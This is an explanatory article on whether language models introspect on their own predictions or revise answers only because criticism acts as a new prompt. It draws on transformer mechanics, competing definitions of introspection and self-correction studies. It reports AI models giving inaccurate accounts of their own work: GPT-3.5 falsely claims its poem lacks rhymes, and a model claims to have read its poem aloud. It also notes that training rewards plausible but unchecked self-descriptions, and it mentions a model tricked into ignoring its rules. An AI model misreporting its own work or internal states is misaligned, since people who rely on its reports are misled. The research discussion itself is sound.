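# Can language models inspect their own predictions, or do they only respond to criticism as a new prompt?

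## What the question is, and how a language model produces and revises an answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting text one small piece at a time. Users soon notice that a model will often correct an answer when merely asked whether it was right. The second answer is sometimes better than the first, even though the question adds no new facts. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises an answer without outside information about whether it was correct, and they disagree about how this happens.

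In an early example from March 2023, the robotics researcher Eric Jang asked several chatbots for a poem that does not rhyme and told them to think carefully about the assignment. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, produced rhyming couplets. Jang asked, "did the poem meet the assignment?" GPT-4's reply apologized, admitted the rhymes and offered a second poem that came much closer, though its later stanzas still had a few rhymes. GPT-3.5, an older model, and Anthropic's Claude had also produced rhyming poems, but their replies to the same question defended them. GPT-3.5's reply said that its poem had no rhyme scheme.

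Two explanations fit what GPT-4 did. Under self-inspection, while the model was writing the poem, its computation left some internal trace that the task was going wrong, and Jang's question led the model to draw on that trace. Prompt-driven revision requires far fewer assumptions. The model receives a longer text, which now contains a plainly rhyming poem and the kind of question people ask when something is wrong, and it produces what usually follows such a question, an apology and another try. More precisely, a revision involves self-inspection if it depends, by an internal route, on the model's internal states and is about them, and it is prompt-driven if the visible text explains all of it.

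The poem doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Its rhymes are on the page, so GPT-4 could have found them by reading its earlier output as any reader would. GPT-3.5 and Claude may have missed them only because they were worse at reading. Jang concluded that models can criticise a piece of text better than they can generate it, which may well be true and doesn't require them to inspect their own predictions. A test that separated the explanations would have to depend on something inside the model that the text does not show, and knowing what is inside the model helps in constructing one.

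### From a prompt to an answer

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. Given "So long and thanks for", its example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and less to other words. If the software picks "all" and adds it to the text, the model predicts the next word from the longer text, and now assigns "the" a probability of 0.77.

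Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The software splits the text into tokens, replaces each with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a network. Each run of the network over the text so far, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. This set of probabilities is the output distribution. The software then picks one token from the distribution, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature affects how likely it is to pick a token other than the most probable one. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply. The resulting text contains only the chosen tokens, not the probabilities of the alternatives.

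Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer. It consists of a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so, and at each layer the network computes a list of numbers for every token position. That list is the hidden state of that position at that layer (researchers also speak of activations). The textbook's transformer chapter, in Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft, describes how the contents change on the way up. In the early layers the hidden state represents the current token. In the highest layers it usually represents the token to come, since training has shaped it for that prediction. At the last position a final step turns the top hidden state $h_N$ into one score per vocabulary item and then into probabilities:

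$$y = \text{softmax}(h_N E^{\top})$$

Here $E$ is a table of trained numbers with a row for each token, and softmax converts any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

Hidden states at different positions would know nothing of each other without attention, the mechanism that moves information between them. Take the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". To build a useful hidden state for "it", the network needs material from "chicken" and "road". Each position therefore produces three vectors from its hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the resulting scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and adds up the values in proportion:

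$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The condition $j \le i$ means that a position can draw on earlier positions and on itself, never on later ones.

Because no position attends to later ones, text that arrives later cannot change the hidden states of earlier positions. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) calls this property causal prefix invariance. It allows the software to compute the keys and values for each position once and store them in the key-value cache. In the notation of *InfoFlow KV* (2026), the key for position $t$ at layer $\ell$ is $k_t^{\ell} = W_K^{\ell} h_t^{\ell}$, a fixed matrix times the hidden state, and the value has the same form with a different matrix. Attention can use the stored keys and values at every later step. Engineers introduced the cache to save time. If the software discarded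 it and reran the network over the whole text, it would get the same numbers, apart from rounding differences.

A chatbot's network receives the whole conversation as a single text. The text begins with a system prompt, an instruction from the developer that the user normally does not see, and continues with the user's question, the model's answer and whatever the user types next. When the user adds "are you sure?", the text grows by a few tokens. As the network processes them, attention at each new position can read keys and values from all the earlier positions, including those where the model was composing its answer. The weights, the trained numbers that define the network, do not change. Whether reading the stored keys and values gives a model real access to its earlier states is disputed.

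The same picture makes it plausible that a model revises its answer because criticism acts as a new prompt. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a language model can answer questions because its training text contains so many questions followed by answers, which makes an answer a high-probability continuation of a question. By the same reasoning, a correction is a likely continuation of an expression of doubt, since corrections often follow doubts in ordinary writing. Later training, in which developers show the model examples of good replies and reward the replies that people prefer, may well strengthen this tendency.

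### What "its own predictions" can mean

The question of whether a model can inspect its own predictions has at least three meanings, which the literature does not always distinguish. The prediction may be the written answer, meaning the tokens that were sampled. It may be the output distribution those tokens were sampled from, which also includes other tokens that were likely. Or it may be the hidden states that produced the distribution, which can contain much more information, such as which facts or associations influenced the answer.

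*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes generation in a way that keeps the three distinct. Each step takes in the newest token, $w_t$, and the cache from the step before, $C_{t-1}$. It yields an updated cache $C_t$ and a final-layer output $z_t$, and the output distribution $P_t$ comes from $z_t$:

$$C_{t-1},\, w_t \;\longrightarrow\; C_t,\, z_t \qquad \text{and then} \qquad z_t \;\longrightarrow\; P_t$$

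The next step receives the cache and the newly drawn token, but not $z_t$ or the probabilities. The written answer is therefore always available to the model, as it is to anyone else with the transcript. The cached keys and values come from the computation that led to the probabilities and may contain enough information to reconstruct them in part. The hidden states are available only through those keys and values.

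Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. To find a mistake in a sum it has just written, a model needs only the sum and some arithmetic, and it could do as well with a sum someone else wrote. Jang's poem is an example of this kind of checking. Retaining some trace of having nearly given a different answer would be a separate ability, and a model might have it without retaining any trace of why it nearly gave that answer.

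### Two answers and one follow-up

Suppose a model faces two multiple-choice questions, each with options A and B. Its output distribution gives A 55 per cent and B 45 per cent on the first question, and A 99 per cent and B 1 per cent on the second. Sampling produces "A" both times, and both times the user responds, "Are you sure?"

The model gives the same single-letter reply to the close question and the lopsided one. If it draws on a trace of the earlier computation when asked "are you sure?", it should retract the 55 per cent answer more often than the 99 per cent answer, because the traces differ. If it responds only to the pressure in the follow-up question, it should retract both at about the same rate.

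The prediction is less clean than this, because the questions are visible as well as the letter. If the close question is about an obscure treaty and the lopsided one is about the capital of France, any competent reader can tell which answer is more likely to be wrong. A model that had learned to retract answers to questions that look hard would retract the treaty answer more often, without needing any information about its own earlier state. For example, Jang worried that the question "is that answer correct?" might make GPT-4 revise regardless, and so checked that the model would keep its answers when multiplying numbers between 1 and 20. It did, whereas it had revised a wrong answer to 53,467 times 76,935 (into another wrong answer). The check shows that the question does not force a retraction, but not that GPT-4 consulted anything internal, since the difference in difficulty is obvious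 from the digits.

Researchers therefore have to control for difficulty that shows in the text. They can match close and lopsided questions so that they look equally hard, or give the transcript to a different model and see whether it can pick out the doubtful answers just as well. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that simple classifiers given only the input could match language models on tests that other researchers had thought required access to hidden states.

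Even with good matching, the model can respond to "are you sure?" by reading the question again and working out a new answer. If the new attempt has the same probabilities as the original and ignores the letter already given, the model will produce B in 45 cases out of 100 on the close question and in 1 out of 100 on the lopsided one. Revisions would then follow the original confidence very closely, even though the model had only repeated the computation without consulting its earlier state. This counts as prompt-driven revision, because the second attempt uses only the text of the question. To rule this out, an experimenter has to separate the earlier state from the text, for instance by altering the stored numbers while keeping every word the same.

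### What would count as introspection

No agreed definition of introspection exists to settle such cases. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) recounts that philosophers and psychologists still argue over what it is in humans, and some regard it as an elaborate illusion. Researchers who study language models have therefore written down conditions for introspection, and three sets of conditions recur in the experiments.

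*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) lists four criteria that apply to a model's descriptions of its internal state. Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

The accuracy criterion requires the description to be true. But a true description may not depend on the state it describes. A model may correctly call itself a transformer because developers trained it on text that said so, without having examined its own architecture. The grounding criterion therefore requires the description to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. Internality requires that this influence not run through the model's own written output. Lindsey's example of a failure is a model that someone has tricked into ignoring its rules, and which recognises this from the odd replies it has already given. This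 recognition is useful, but anyone could reach the same conclusion by reading the transcript.

The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to state and to test. Lindsey imagines an experimenter who stimulates part of a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks the model what it is thinking about. The model begins its reply with "I am thinking about", and the stimulated tendency supplies "love" as the next word. The sentence is accurate and grounded, and it does not depend on earlier output, but the model registered nothing about its own state before the final word. Lindsey requires the model to register its state before describing it, and to base the description on an internal representation of that state (something like "a thought about love") rather than on the impulse to say the word. Experimenters can address this by asking a question that the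 impulse cannot answer by itself, such as whether the model notices any unexpected thought, because a tendency to say "love" does not produce a "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence only and does not claim to have demonstrated metacognitive representations directly.

In the example above, simply switching from A to B would not meet these criteria, because a new letter does not describe anything. A reply saying that B had been a close second could meet them. It would be accurate for the 55 per cent answer, and it would be grounded if the model withheld the same remark about the 99 per cent answer for the right reason.

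Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a test in response to a more permissive definition of introspection from Comşa and Shanahan (2025). In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the state to the report. In their case study, a model wrote a sentence and then judged from it whether its own temperature setting was high or low. Song and colleagues object with a counterexample. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows the person the reading when they wake, and the person correctly reports a fever. The bodily state caused the reading and the reading caused the report, so the report meets the permissive definition, but nobody would call it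 introspection.

The thermometer case lacks privileged access. The term comes from philosophy, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. People can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, and nobody else can find out in that way. Song and colleagues define introspection in an AI system as a process that yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could run with the same amount of computation or less. The process can make mistakes and still qualify. A model that judges its temperature from its own sentence does not meet this definition, because an outsider could judge it from the same sentence with no more computation. A model that drew the temperature from its internal configuration would meet it if an outsider needed a probe (a classifier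 trained to read a property out of hidden states) that took more computation.

The definition has to limit how much computation an outsider can use, because otherwise no model would ever have an advantage over outsiders. The weights and the text determine a transformer's hidden states, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it on the same question and read off the 55 and the 45 exactly. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that a model with a shortcut for finding the value of a single neuron with little computation would meet the definition as written. They suggest that one could amend the definition to exclude such low-level states.

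Singh and colleagues accept that privileged access is necessary, meaning that a report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. An unmodified model can't literally meet this requirement, because its states follow from its input. In practice, the researchers ask whether a simple classifier that sees only the input can do as well as the model.

Their main contribution is to require second-order computation for introspection, in addition to privileged access. The report must come from a representation of another representation, with a content such as "my answer was produced by guessing". Privileged access alone is not enough, because every computation in a language model uses hidden states. When a model judges whether a film review is favourable, it reads that judgement out of its hidden states, and no one concludes that it has introspected on its representation of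 the review. They compare second-order computation to reflection in programming. A reflective program can use the values in its memory, as any program does, and can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a hidden state, roughly its overall size, passes a threshold. If tampering tends to enlarge hidden states, the rule will detect it reliably and report it accurately, based on the hidden state itself rather than on any earlier output. Yet the rule can do this without representing the hidden state as a hidden state, just as the metal strip in a thermostat needs no notion of temperature.

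Singh and colleagues do not offer a direct test for the difference, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another, but they suggest what better evidence would look like. A genuine representation of abnormal processing should respond to several kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the model should use it, for example to hedge an answer. It should also respond to tampering even without the usual cue, a large hidden state, and should not respond to a large hidden state when there is no tampering.

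This standard is deliberately demanding. Singh and colleagues apply it to the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states. They grant that other accounts of self-knowledge, on which people learn about their own minds by much the same inference they apply to others, would be easier to meet. The tripwire could also apply to the example of the two answers. In a hypothetical model, a gap of less than twenty points between the top two options could leave a mark in the cache that directly raises the probability of a retraction when a doubtful question follows. The model would then withdraw the 55 per cent answer and keep the 99 per cent one, even if the two questions were matched for visible difficulty. If no outsider could identify the close call as reliably with the same amount of computation, the model would have the advantage that Song and colleagues look for.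 Singh and colleagues would still ask whether anything in the model represented the close call as a fact about its own answer.

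## The argument that a transformer cannot see its own workings

The hypothetical model with the tripwire kept a mark of a close call in its cache, and the mark took effect when a doubtful question followed. According to a common argument, no transformer could do this, because a transformer has no access to its own internal states and no spare part with which to watch itself. At full strength the argument has four premises:

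1. Only the sampled token passes from one forward pass to the next. Everything else that the network computed is lost.
2. The network runs one way, from the text at the bottom to the prediction at the top, so nothing in it can look back.
3. Every node (each of the small computing units that make up the network) is busy predicting text. None is free to watch the others.
4. Training rewards self-descriptions that sound plausible to a reader, and nobody compares them with the hidden states they describe.

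If all this is true, a model asked "are you sure?" can use only the words in the conversation to answer, and its correction merely continues a text that contains criticism.

The claims about the sampled token and the one-way network concern what the design permits. If they were right, no amount of training could give a model access to its earlier states. The claim about rewards is weaker because it concerns only what models are likely to have learned. The conclusion that a transformer "cannot" see its own workings therefore depends mostly on the claims about the design, which are the easiest to check.

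### What reaches the next forward pass

The forum post *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* states the single-token premise in nearly its strongest form, although its subject is how AI systems reason in writing. According to the post, a forward pass may compute a thousand times more information than a token holds, but for the next pass all of it is "deleted" except the token. The token carries about 17 bits, because picking one item from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits.

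The post dismisses the key-value cache because a transformer would have nearly the same thoughts without one, only more slowly. That is correct, but it doesn't support the premise. Attention gives later positions access to earlier hidden states, and without a cache the network would recompute those states and attention would still read them. The post also quotes a better description from *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario. According to that description, later forward passes can access the model's intermediate activations for earlier tokens, and information has to travel through tokens only when it goes from later layers back to earlier ones.

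The amounts are easy to work out for a model with a public design. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and its hidden state at each position is a list of 8,192 numbers. At every layer it computes eight keys and eight values per position, each with 128 numbers. One token therefore adds

$$2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 80 = 163{,}840$$

numbers to the cache. At 16 bits per number this comes to about 2.6 million bits, or 328 kilobytes. The token itself, from a vocabulary of about 128,000, carries just under 17 bits, so the cache entry is some 150,000 times larger.

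This ratio somewhat overstates how much useful information the cache holds, because it measures storage. Much of what the cache stores is redundant, since a hidden state usually changes only a little from one layer to the next. Half of the cache is keys, which mostly determine where attention goes, while the content that attention retrieves comes from the values. And the 2,048 numbers that one layer stores for a position cannot preserve everything in a hidden state of 8,192. But the ratio is so large that these corrections hardly matter. If only one stored bit in a thousand were useful, the cache would still hold about 2,600 useful bits for each token.

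In the earlier example, the model gave A 55 per cent and B 45 per cent. Suppose that, just before the model answers, the hidden state coming out of layer 50 contains something like "A, though B is close". Layer 51 computes a key and a value from that hidden state, and the software stores both. The software then samples "A", and the user types "are you sure?" When the network processes the new tokens, layer 51 compares their queries with the stored keys. If the earlier key matches, its value feeds into the new hidden state, and the 29 layers above can use it. Ordinary attention makes this possible, but trained models may not have learned to use it this way. Lindsey tested this by changing models' internal states and reports that the models have some ability to recall earlier ones.

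This example also uses only forward connections. The network does run one way, but it doesn't follow that it can't look back at an earlier state. Reading a finished state takes only a forward connection, and a backward one would be needed only to change it. Even within a single forward pass, the higher layers read what the lower layers have just produced. Ackerman, in *Introspection in LLMs*, requires introspection to take place within one forward pass, because once a model has written something down, it is hard to distinguish direct knowledge of its state from an inference based on the writing.

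One defence of model introspection also points to the number of routes that information can take. To get from one hidden state to another that lies $n$ layers higher and $m$ positions later, information can move to the right at any of those layers, by any number of positions. The number of routes is therefore the number of ways to divide $m$ positions among $n$ layers:

$$\binom{m+n-1}{n-1}$$

For ten layers and ten positions there are 92,378 routes, and for 20 layers and 100 positions there are more than $10^{21}$. All the routes run through the same hidden states, so however many there are, they cannot carry more information than those states can hold. But the number of routes does suggest that a trace of an earlier state may not stay separate, since the network can blend it with other information many times along the way.

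### What stays out of reach

The one-way design does block something, though, and Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain what it is. If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state that comes out of layer $\ell$ at position $i$, then

$$h_i^{\ell} = F^{\ell}\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, \ldots, h_i^{\ell-1}\right)$$

where $F^{\ell}$ stands for everything layer $\ell$ does. A layer can draw only on what the layers beneath it computed, at the same position or earlier ones. If a result first appears at layer 60, then layers 1 to 60 cannot use it at any later position.

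Mozer and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a story about Fred, who takes a day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When a user asked what Fred should wear on his feet, Gemini 2.5 Flash took the bank to be a river bank. The user then asked whether Fred would find an ATM there, and the model said this was highly likely, without noting the change of meaning. Mozer and colleagues explain this with findings from Lepori and colleagues, who studied a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. In the early layers, the hidden state at "bank" mixes the two meanings. The model settles on the river meaning only at a later layer, the sixth block in their diagram. When it processes later words, the first five blocks cannot access that result, so they fall back on the usual association between banks and ATMs. Newer models rarely make this mistake, but their design still has the same limit.

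The limit on a model's access to its own predictions matters most in the last layers. Llama 3 70B computes its output distribution from the hidden state that leaves layer 80, its final layer. No later layer computes a key or value from that state, so it never enters the cache. The closest cached information comes from the state that enters layer 80, and a later position can read this only at its own layer 80, when hardly any computation remains before the next prediction. The model therefore can't look up that B had 45 per cent. It can read signs from earlier layers, for example that two answers were both strongly represented at layer 50, which usually goes with a close result. The later position then has about thirty layers in which to turn that sign into a reply such as "I nearly said B", but almost none if the sign first forms at layer 78.

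Two other things leave no trace in the hidden state. A layer may work something out partway through its computation without adding it to the hidden state, so later positions can't read it. The random draw that picks the token also happens outside the network. Suppose the software runs the 55-to-45 question twice and draws A the first time and B the second. The hidden states are the same in both runs up to the draw. The model may have access to whatever made A slightly more probable than B, but nothing inside it explains why the two runs ended differently. If the model says that a particular reason decided its choice of A, it is wrong, because the random draw decided between A and B.

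A model can get around the depth limit by writing. If it writes "I am torn between A and B", those tokens enter at the bottom of the network, and every layer can use them at later positions. But anyone with the transcript can use them too, so the model loses its advantage over an outsider. Writing a state down also doesn't guarantee the model will use it. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3, in its fast setting, to think of a number from 1 to 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. No number fits all three answers. In its thinking mode, the model first wrote down 42 in its reasoning, but still answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

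Mozer and colleagues conclude that language models need recurrence, meaning connections that carry results from deep layers back to shallow ones at later steps. Researchers have built several such designs, so the limit applies to the standard transformer and could disappear in later models.

### Internal states that the text determines

The single-token premise also came up in a dispute over the definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, which asks for a causal process connecting an internal state with the report about it. In one of its case studies, a model wrote a poem and then described how it had written it. A critic objected online that the state in which the model wrote the poem was gone for good once the poem was finished, so that only the words could connect it with the later description. A reader replied that the same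 text would always reproduce the same state. The critic then retracted the objection, conceding that it was false of modern transformers with a cache, at least while the conversation fits within the maximum length a model can process. (Once the oldest tokens drop out, the network would be computing its states from a different text, and they could come out differently.)

The reader's reply is right, but sceptics can use it too. A transformer responds to its prompt by computing internal states and using them. Sceptics may overlook this and conclude that hidden states contribute nothing, because the text and the weights determine every hidden state and therefore the probabilities for every reply. Defenders of introspection sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat the cache as a store of knowledge beyond the text, because it holds so many numbers. Both sides wrongly assume that a model can't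 respond to its prompt and use its internal states at the same time.

Singh and colleagues express the relation in terms of information theory. Let $t$ be a text, $h(t)$ the hidden states a model computes from it, and $y(t)$ some label that depends on those hidden states. Then

$$I(t;\, y(t)) \le I(t;\, h(t)) \le H(t)$$

Here $I$ measures how much information one quantity provides about another, and $H(t)$ is the amount of information in the text. Hidden states cannot contain information about the text that is not in the text itself. They contain the result of processing it with these particular weights, which someone who has only the transcript may be unable to work out. Similarly, the question "what is 17 times 24?" fully determines the answer 408, but a person who has done the multiplication and noted the result has an answer that a person with only the question must still work out.

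The argument's conclusion that a correction is only a continuation of critical text therefore depends entirely on the word "only". Every reply continues the text before it, and a reply based on a trace of the near tie would too. The useful question is whether the reply would have been different if the words had all stayed the same but the first attempt had left a different trace.

### Whether monitoring needs parts of its own

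The premise about busy nodes can be true even if attention reads every earlier state, because some part of the network still has to use what attention retrieves. The intuition is that whatever observes a process has to be separate from it.

Some researchers have built networks this way. The cognitive scientist Axel Cleeremans and colleagues connected two small networks. The first learned a simple task, and the second took the first's internal states as input and learned a task about them, such as betting on whether the first network's answer was right. Several tools for language models have a similar structure. Probes read confidence or truthfulness from a model's hidden states, and add-on modules use the same states to predict whether an answer is wrong. Singh and colleagues also describe Activation Oracles, language models trained to take activations as input and answer questions about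 them in plain English.

A separate monitor is possible, but it isn't sufficient for self-inspection. If a probe's output goes only to a researcher's screen, it doesn't affect the model's next reply. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden states, where the model's higher layers could also read it, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

A transformer probably doesn't need a separate monitor to inspect its own workings. Every layer after the first takes the output of the layer below as its input, so nearly all of the network can already read the states of some other part. A node used for prediction can also do monitoring, if monitoring improves the prediction. In ordinary writing, for example, people hedge answers they are unsure of, so a model that has to predict whether a hedge comes next may benefit from representing how well supported the answer is.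 The same nodes can contribute to that and to many other things. As Ackerman notes, a model doesn't need a neuron for "I believe that X". A pattern of activity that functions as if it represented this would be enough.

A study by Macar and colleagues, summarised by Singh and colleagues, provides evidence of such shared machinery. They identified a circuit, distributed across the model Gemma 3 27B, that detects anomalies in the model's activations. Nobody had set parts of Gemma aside for this. Adding a single learned vector increased the model's reports of detection by about 75 per cent, for concepts not used in learning the vector, and left the underlying computation largely intact. Singh and colleagues caution that the circuit may work like the tripwire, reacting to something unusual without representing it as a fact about the model's own processing. Even so, the circuit counts against the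 idea that a network trained to predict text has no capacity left to monitor itself.

Singh and colleagues may seem to bring the premise back in another form, since they want evidence of a second-order process distinct from ordinary processing. Their reasons come from research on people. Two people can be equally accurate at a task while one is much better at judging when their own answers are right. Disrupting parts of the prefrontal cortex can impair people's confidence judgements without making them worse at the task. The two processes also fail differently, since a first-order failure produces a wrong answer, while a second-order failure produces misplaced confidence in an answer that may be right.

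These findings show that one process can fail without the other, which doesn't require each to have its own hardware. When two programs run on one processor, one can crash while the other continues. Researchers could show the same for a transformer if they found a change to its hidden states that disrupted its reports about its answers without changing the answers. The premise about busy nodes therefore doesn't show that self-monitoring is impossible, but it does point to a weakness. When the same weights produce an answer and check it, one fault can corrupt both. For example, a model that has learned a false date will tend to mark that date as correct when it checks.

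### What training rewards

The premise about training holds up best, and one can follow it through the stages in which developers train a model.

During pretraining, the longest stage of training, the model learns to predict text that people wrote. A great deal of information about people helps it predict what a novelist or a forum user will write next. It's hard to see how information about its own hidden states would help, unless those states happened to resemble the writer's mental states. The text includes many descriptions of inner life, but they describe human inner life. Ackerman, who thinks the evidence shows very modest and inconsistent introspective abilities, agrees that this is a serious problem. A model trained on so much human talk, and then rewarded for playing a helpful conversation partner, is both able and likely to produce convincing introspective answers from memory. For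 instance, the model that described how it wrote its poem wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times.

In the next stage, people compare replies and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. They can see the replies but not the hidden states, so a model that writes "I wasn't sure about the date" gets the same reward whether or not its hidden states contained any sign of uncertainty.

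Developers later train models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. At this stage the model does learn from its own writing, and it would benefit from noticing when an attempt is going wrong. A sceptic can answer that the model can do this by reading the attempt and criticising it as it would a stranger's. A mechanism that flags unusual activations might also help, but such a flag is several steps short of a representation of the model's own processing that it can reason about and report.

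The best reply to the sceptic is that training can encourage a model to track its own chance of being right. Developers can reward it for answering correctly and for admitting ignorance when it would have been wrong. The middle layers could come to represent confidence, and the later layers could learn to use it to decide whether to answer. Developers would not need to look at the hidden states, because they could check whether the answers were right. The training premise is therefore too general. It applies fully to self-descriptions that are never checked, such as an account of how the model came up with a rhyme, but much less to reports of confidence. Even so, the confidence signal could come largely from visible features of the question, such as the obscurity of a treaty.

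Ackerman responds by testing models without asking them to describe themselves. In one proposed game, the model sees a question and can either answer it, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong, or pass. It indicates its choice with an arbitrary token whose meaning the experimenter has just set. What the model learned from human talk about uncertainty is of little use here, because it has to connect its uncertainty with a new action. The experimenter can then test whether the model passes more often on the questions for which its output distribution was most spread out in a separate run. Ackerman grants that a model could succeed at any one game by relying on something stored in training, but argues that this becomes less likely as the games become more varied.

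A model could learn several such games without gaining a general ability to introspect. If engineers occasionally copied the hidden states from one position to the next and trained a model to count the copies, it would probably learn to do so. But there would be little reason to expect it to get better at reporting its confidence or its reasons, because attention would have to extract different information for each.

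A model may also not connect the word "I" with its own states. In a forum thread, "I" refers to whoever wrote the post. When a model continues a post in which a user describes what they notice when they look inward, the model's own states are irrelevant to the correct continuation. A conversation with a chatbot has much the same form as a thread, so training may never have taught the model that its own states are relevant to what the assistant says. If so, even a model with good access to those states might not use them when it writes as the assistant.

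### Whose state a report is about

A stricter version of this worry rests on what philosophers call immunity to error through misidentification. Someone who feels hungry in the normal way, for example, can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is somebody else. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that introspection requires this immunity and that language models lack it. In the temperature experiment, a model judged its own temperature setting from a sentence it had written. Zakharova compares this to a person who writes a paragraph about elephants and then tries to tell from it whether they were anxious. They may well get it right, but they could do the same with a stranger's paragraph. The model likewise relies on public text, so it could judge that some system has a high temperature without establishing that it is that system.

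This is a convincing account of the temperature experiment, and it agrees with what Song and colleagues found when they examined the same task. But Zakharova's reason is that the model's judgement draws only on its past output. A report that drew on cached hidden states would be different, because attention can retrieve only states from the model's own processing of the conversation, unless an experimenter interferes. This is close to what Zakharova, following the philosopher Gareth Evans, calls the right kind of information, which comes from a source that provides information only about the subject, so the subject doesn't have to work out whom it concerns.

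But even perfect access to these states would not be enough for a model to identify which words it had written. The network processes its own tokens and tokens typed by someone else in exactly the same way, and it produces the hidden states for both. Developers can also place words in the assistant's part of a conversation, where nothing in the text distinguishes them from the model's own. To detect these words, a model would have to compare each token with what it had been about to predict at that point, and the cache preserves only traces of the computation that led to that prediction.

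## Asking a model to check its own answer

A model can access traces of its earlier computation through attention, and some of those traces may differ between reliable and unreliable answers. If asking the model to check its answer led it to use these traces, its second answers should be better than its first. In 2023, two methods seemed to produce this improvement.

Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, has a model write an answer, criticise it and use the criticism to rewrite it. In a task that required coherent sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, the model's coverage of the concepts rose from 44 to 67 per cent. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, has a model comment on its failed attempt and then try again with the comment in its prompt. This markedly improved results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

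In both cases, the model had guidance on its second attempt that it lacked on its first. Self-Refine's first prompt did not make clear that the model had to use every concept, but its later prompts instructed the model to look for missing ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, stated the requirement in the first prompt. GPT-3.5 then covered 81.8 per cent of the concepts on its first attempt, and Self-Refine's correction step lowered this to 75.1 per cent.

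Reflexion had more direct help, because its feedback on HotpotQA came from comparing the model's answer with the correct one. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point this out in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of work published up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check.

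### With and without an answer key

Huang and colleagues had a model review its own answers without telling it whether they were right. They used GSM8K (school math word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday matters) and HotpotQA. They prompted the model to answer each question, then to review its answer and report problems, and then to answer again using the review. Each question went through at most two rounds of review and re-answering.

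In one version of the experiment, software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviews with answer key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
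| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" tested whether models improve their answers by reviewing them. Every score rose when an answer key was used to decide which answers to revise, but without the key no score rose and most fell. GPT-4-Turbo also scored slightly lower on the two tests it took, and Llama 2 70B fell from 62 to 36.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, after two reviews.

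The gains with the answer key may not require any skill at finding mistakes. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Suppose a program replaced each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with a random guess from the other four options, then guessed again from the remaining three if the key showed that guess was wrong. It would find the right answer half the time, since $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac12$. This would raise the score from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent, close to the 89.7 per cent that GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its work.

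### The arithmetic of asking only about mistakes

Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right. When the model reviews its answers, it fixes a share $f$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $b$ of the right ones. Its new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) also splits self-correction into the chance of keeping a right answer, $1-b$, and the chance of correcting a wrong one, $f$.

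Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 answers right and, on review, corrects 30 per cent of its wrong answers but spoils 10 per cent of its right ones. If it reviews everything, it corrects 6 answers and spoils 8, so its accuracy falls to 78 per cent. If someone with the answer key asks it to review only the 20 wrong answers, it corrects the same 6 and has none to spoil, so its accuracy rises to 86 per cent. The model behaves identically in both cases, so the eight-point difference comes from using the answer key to choose which answers it reviews.

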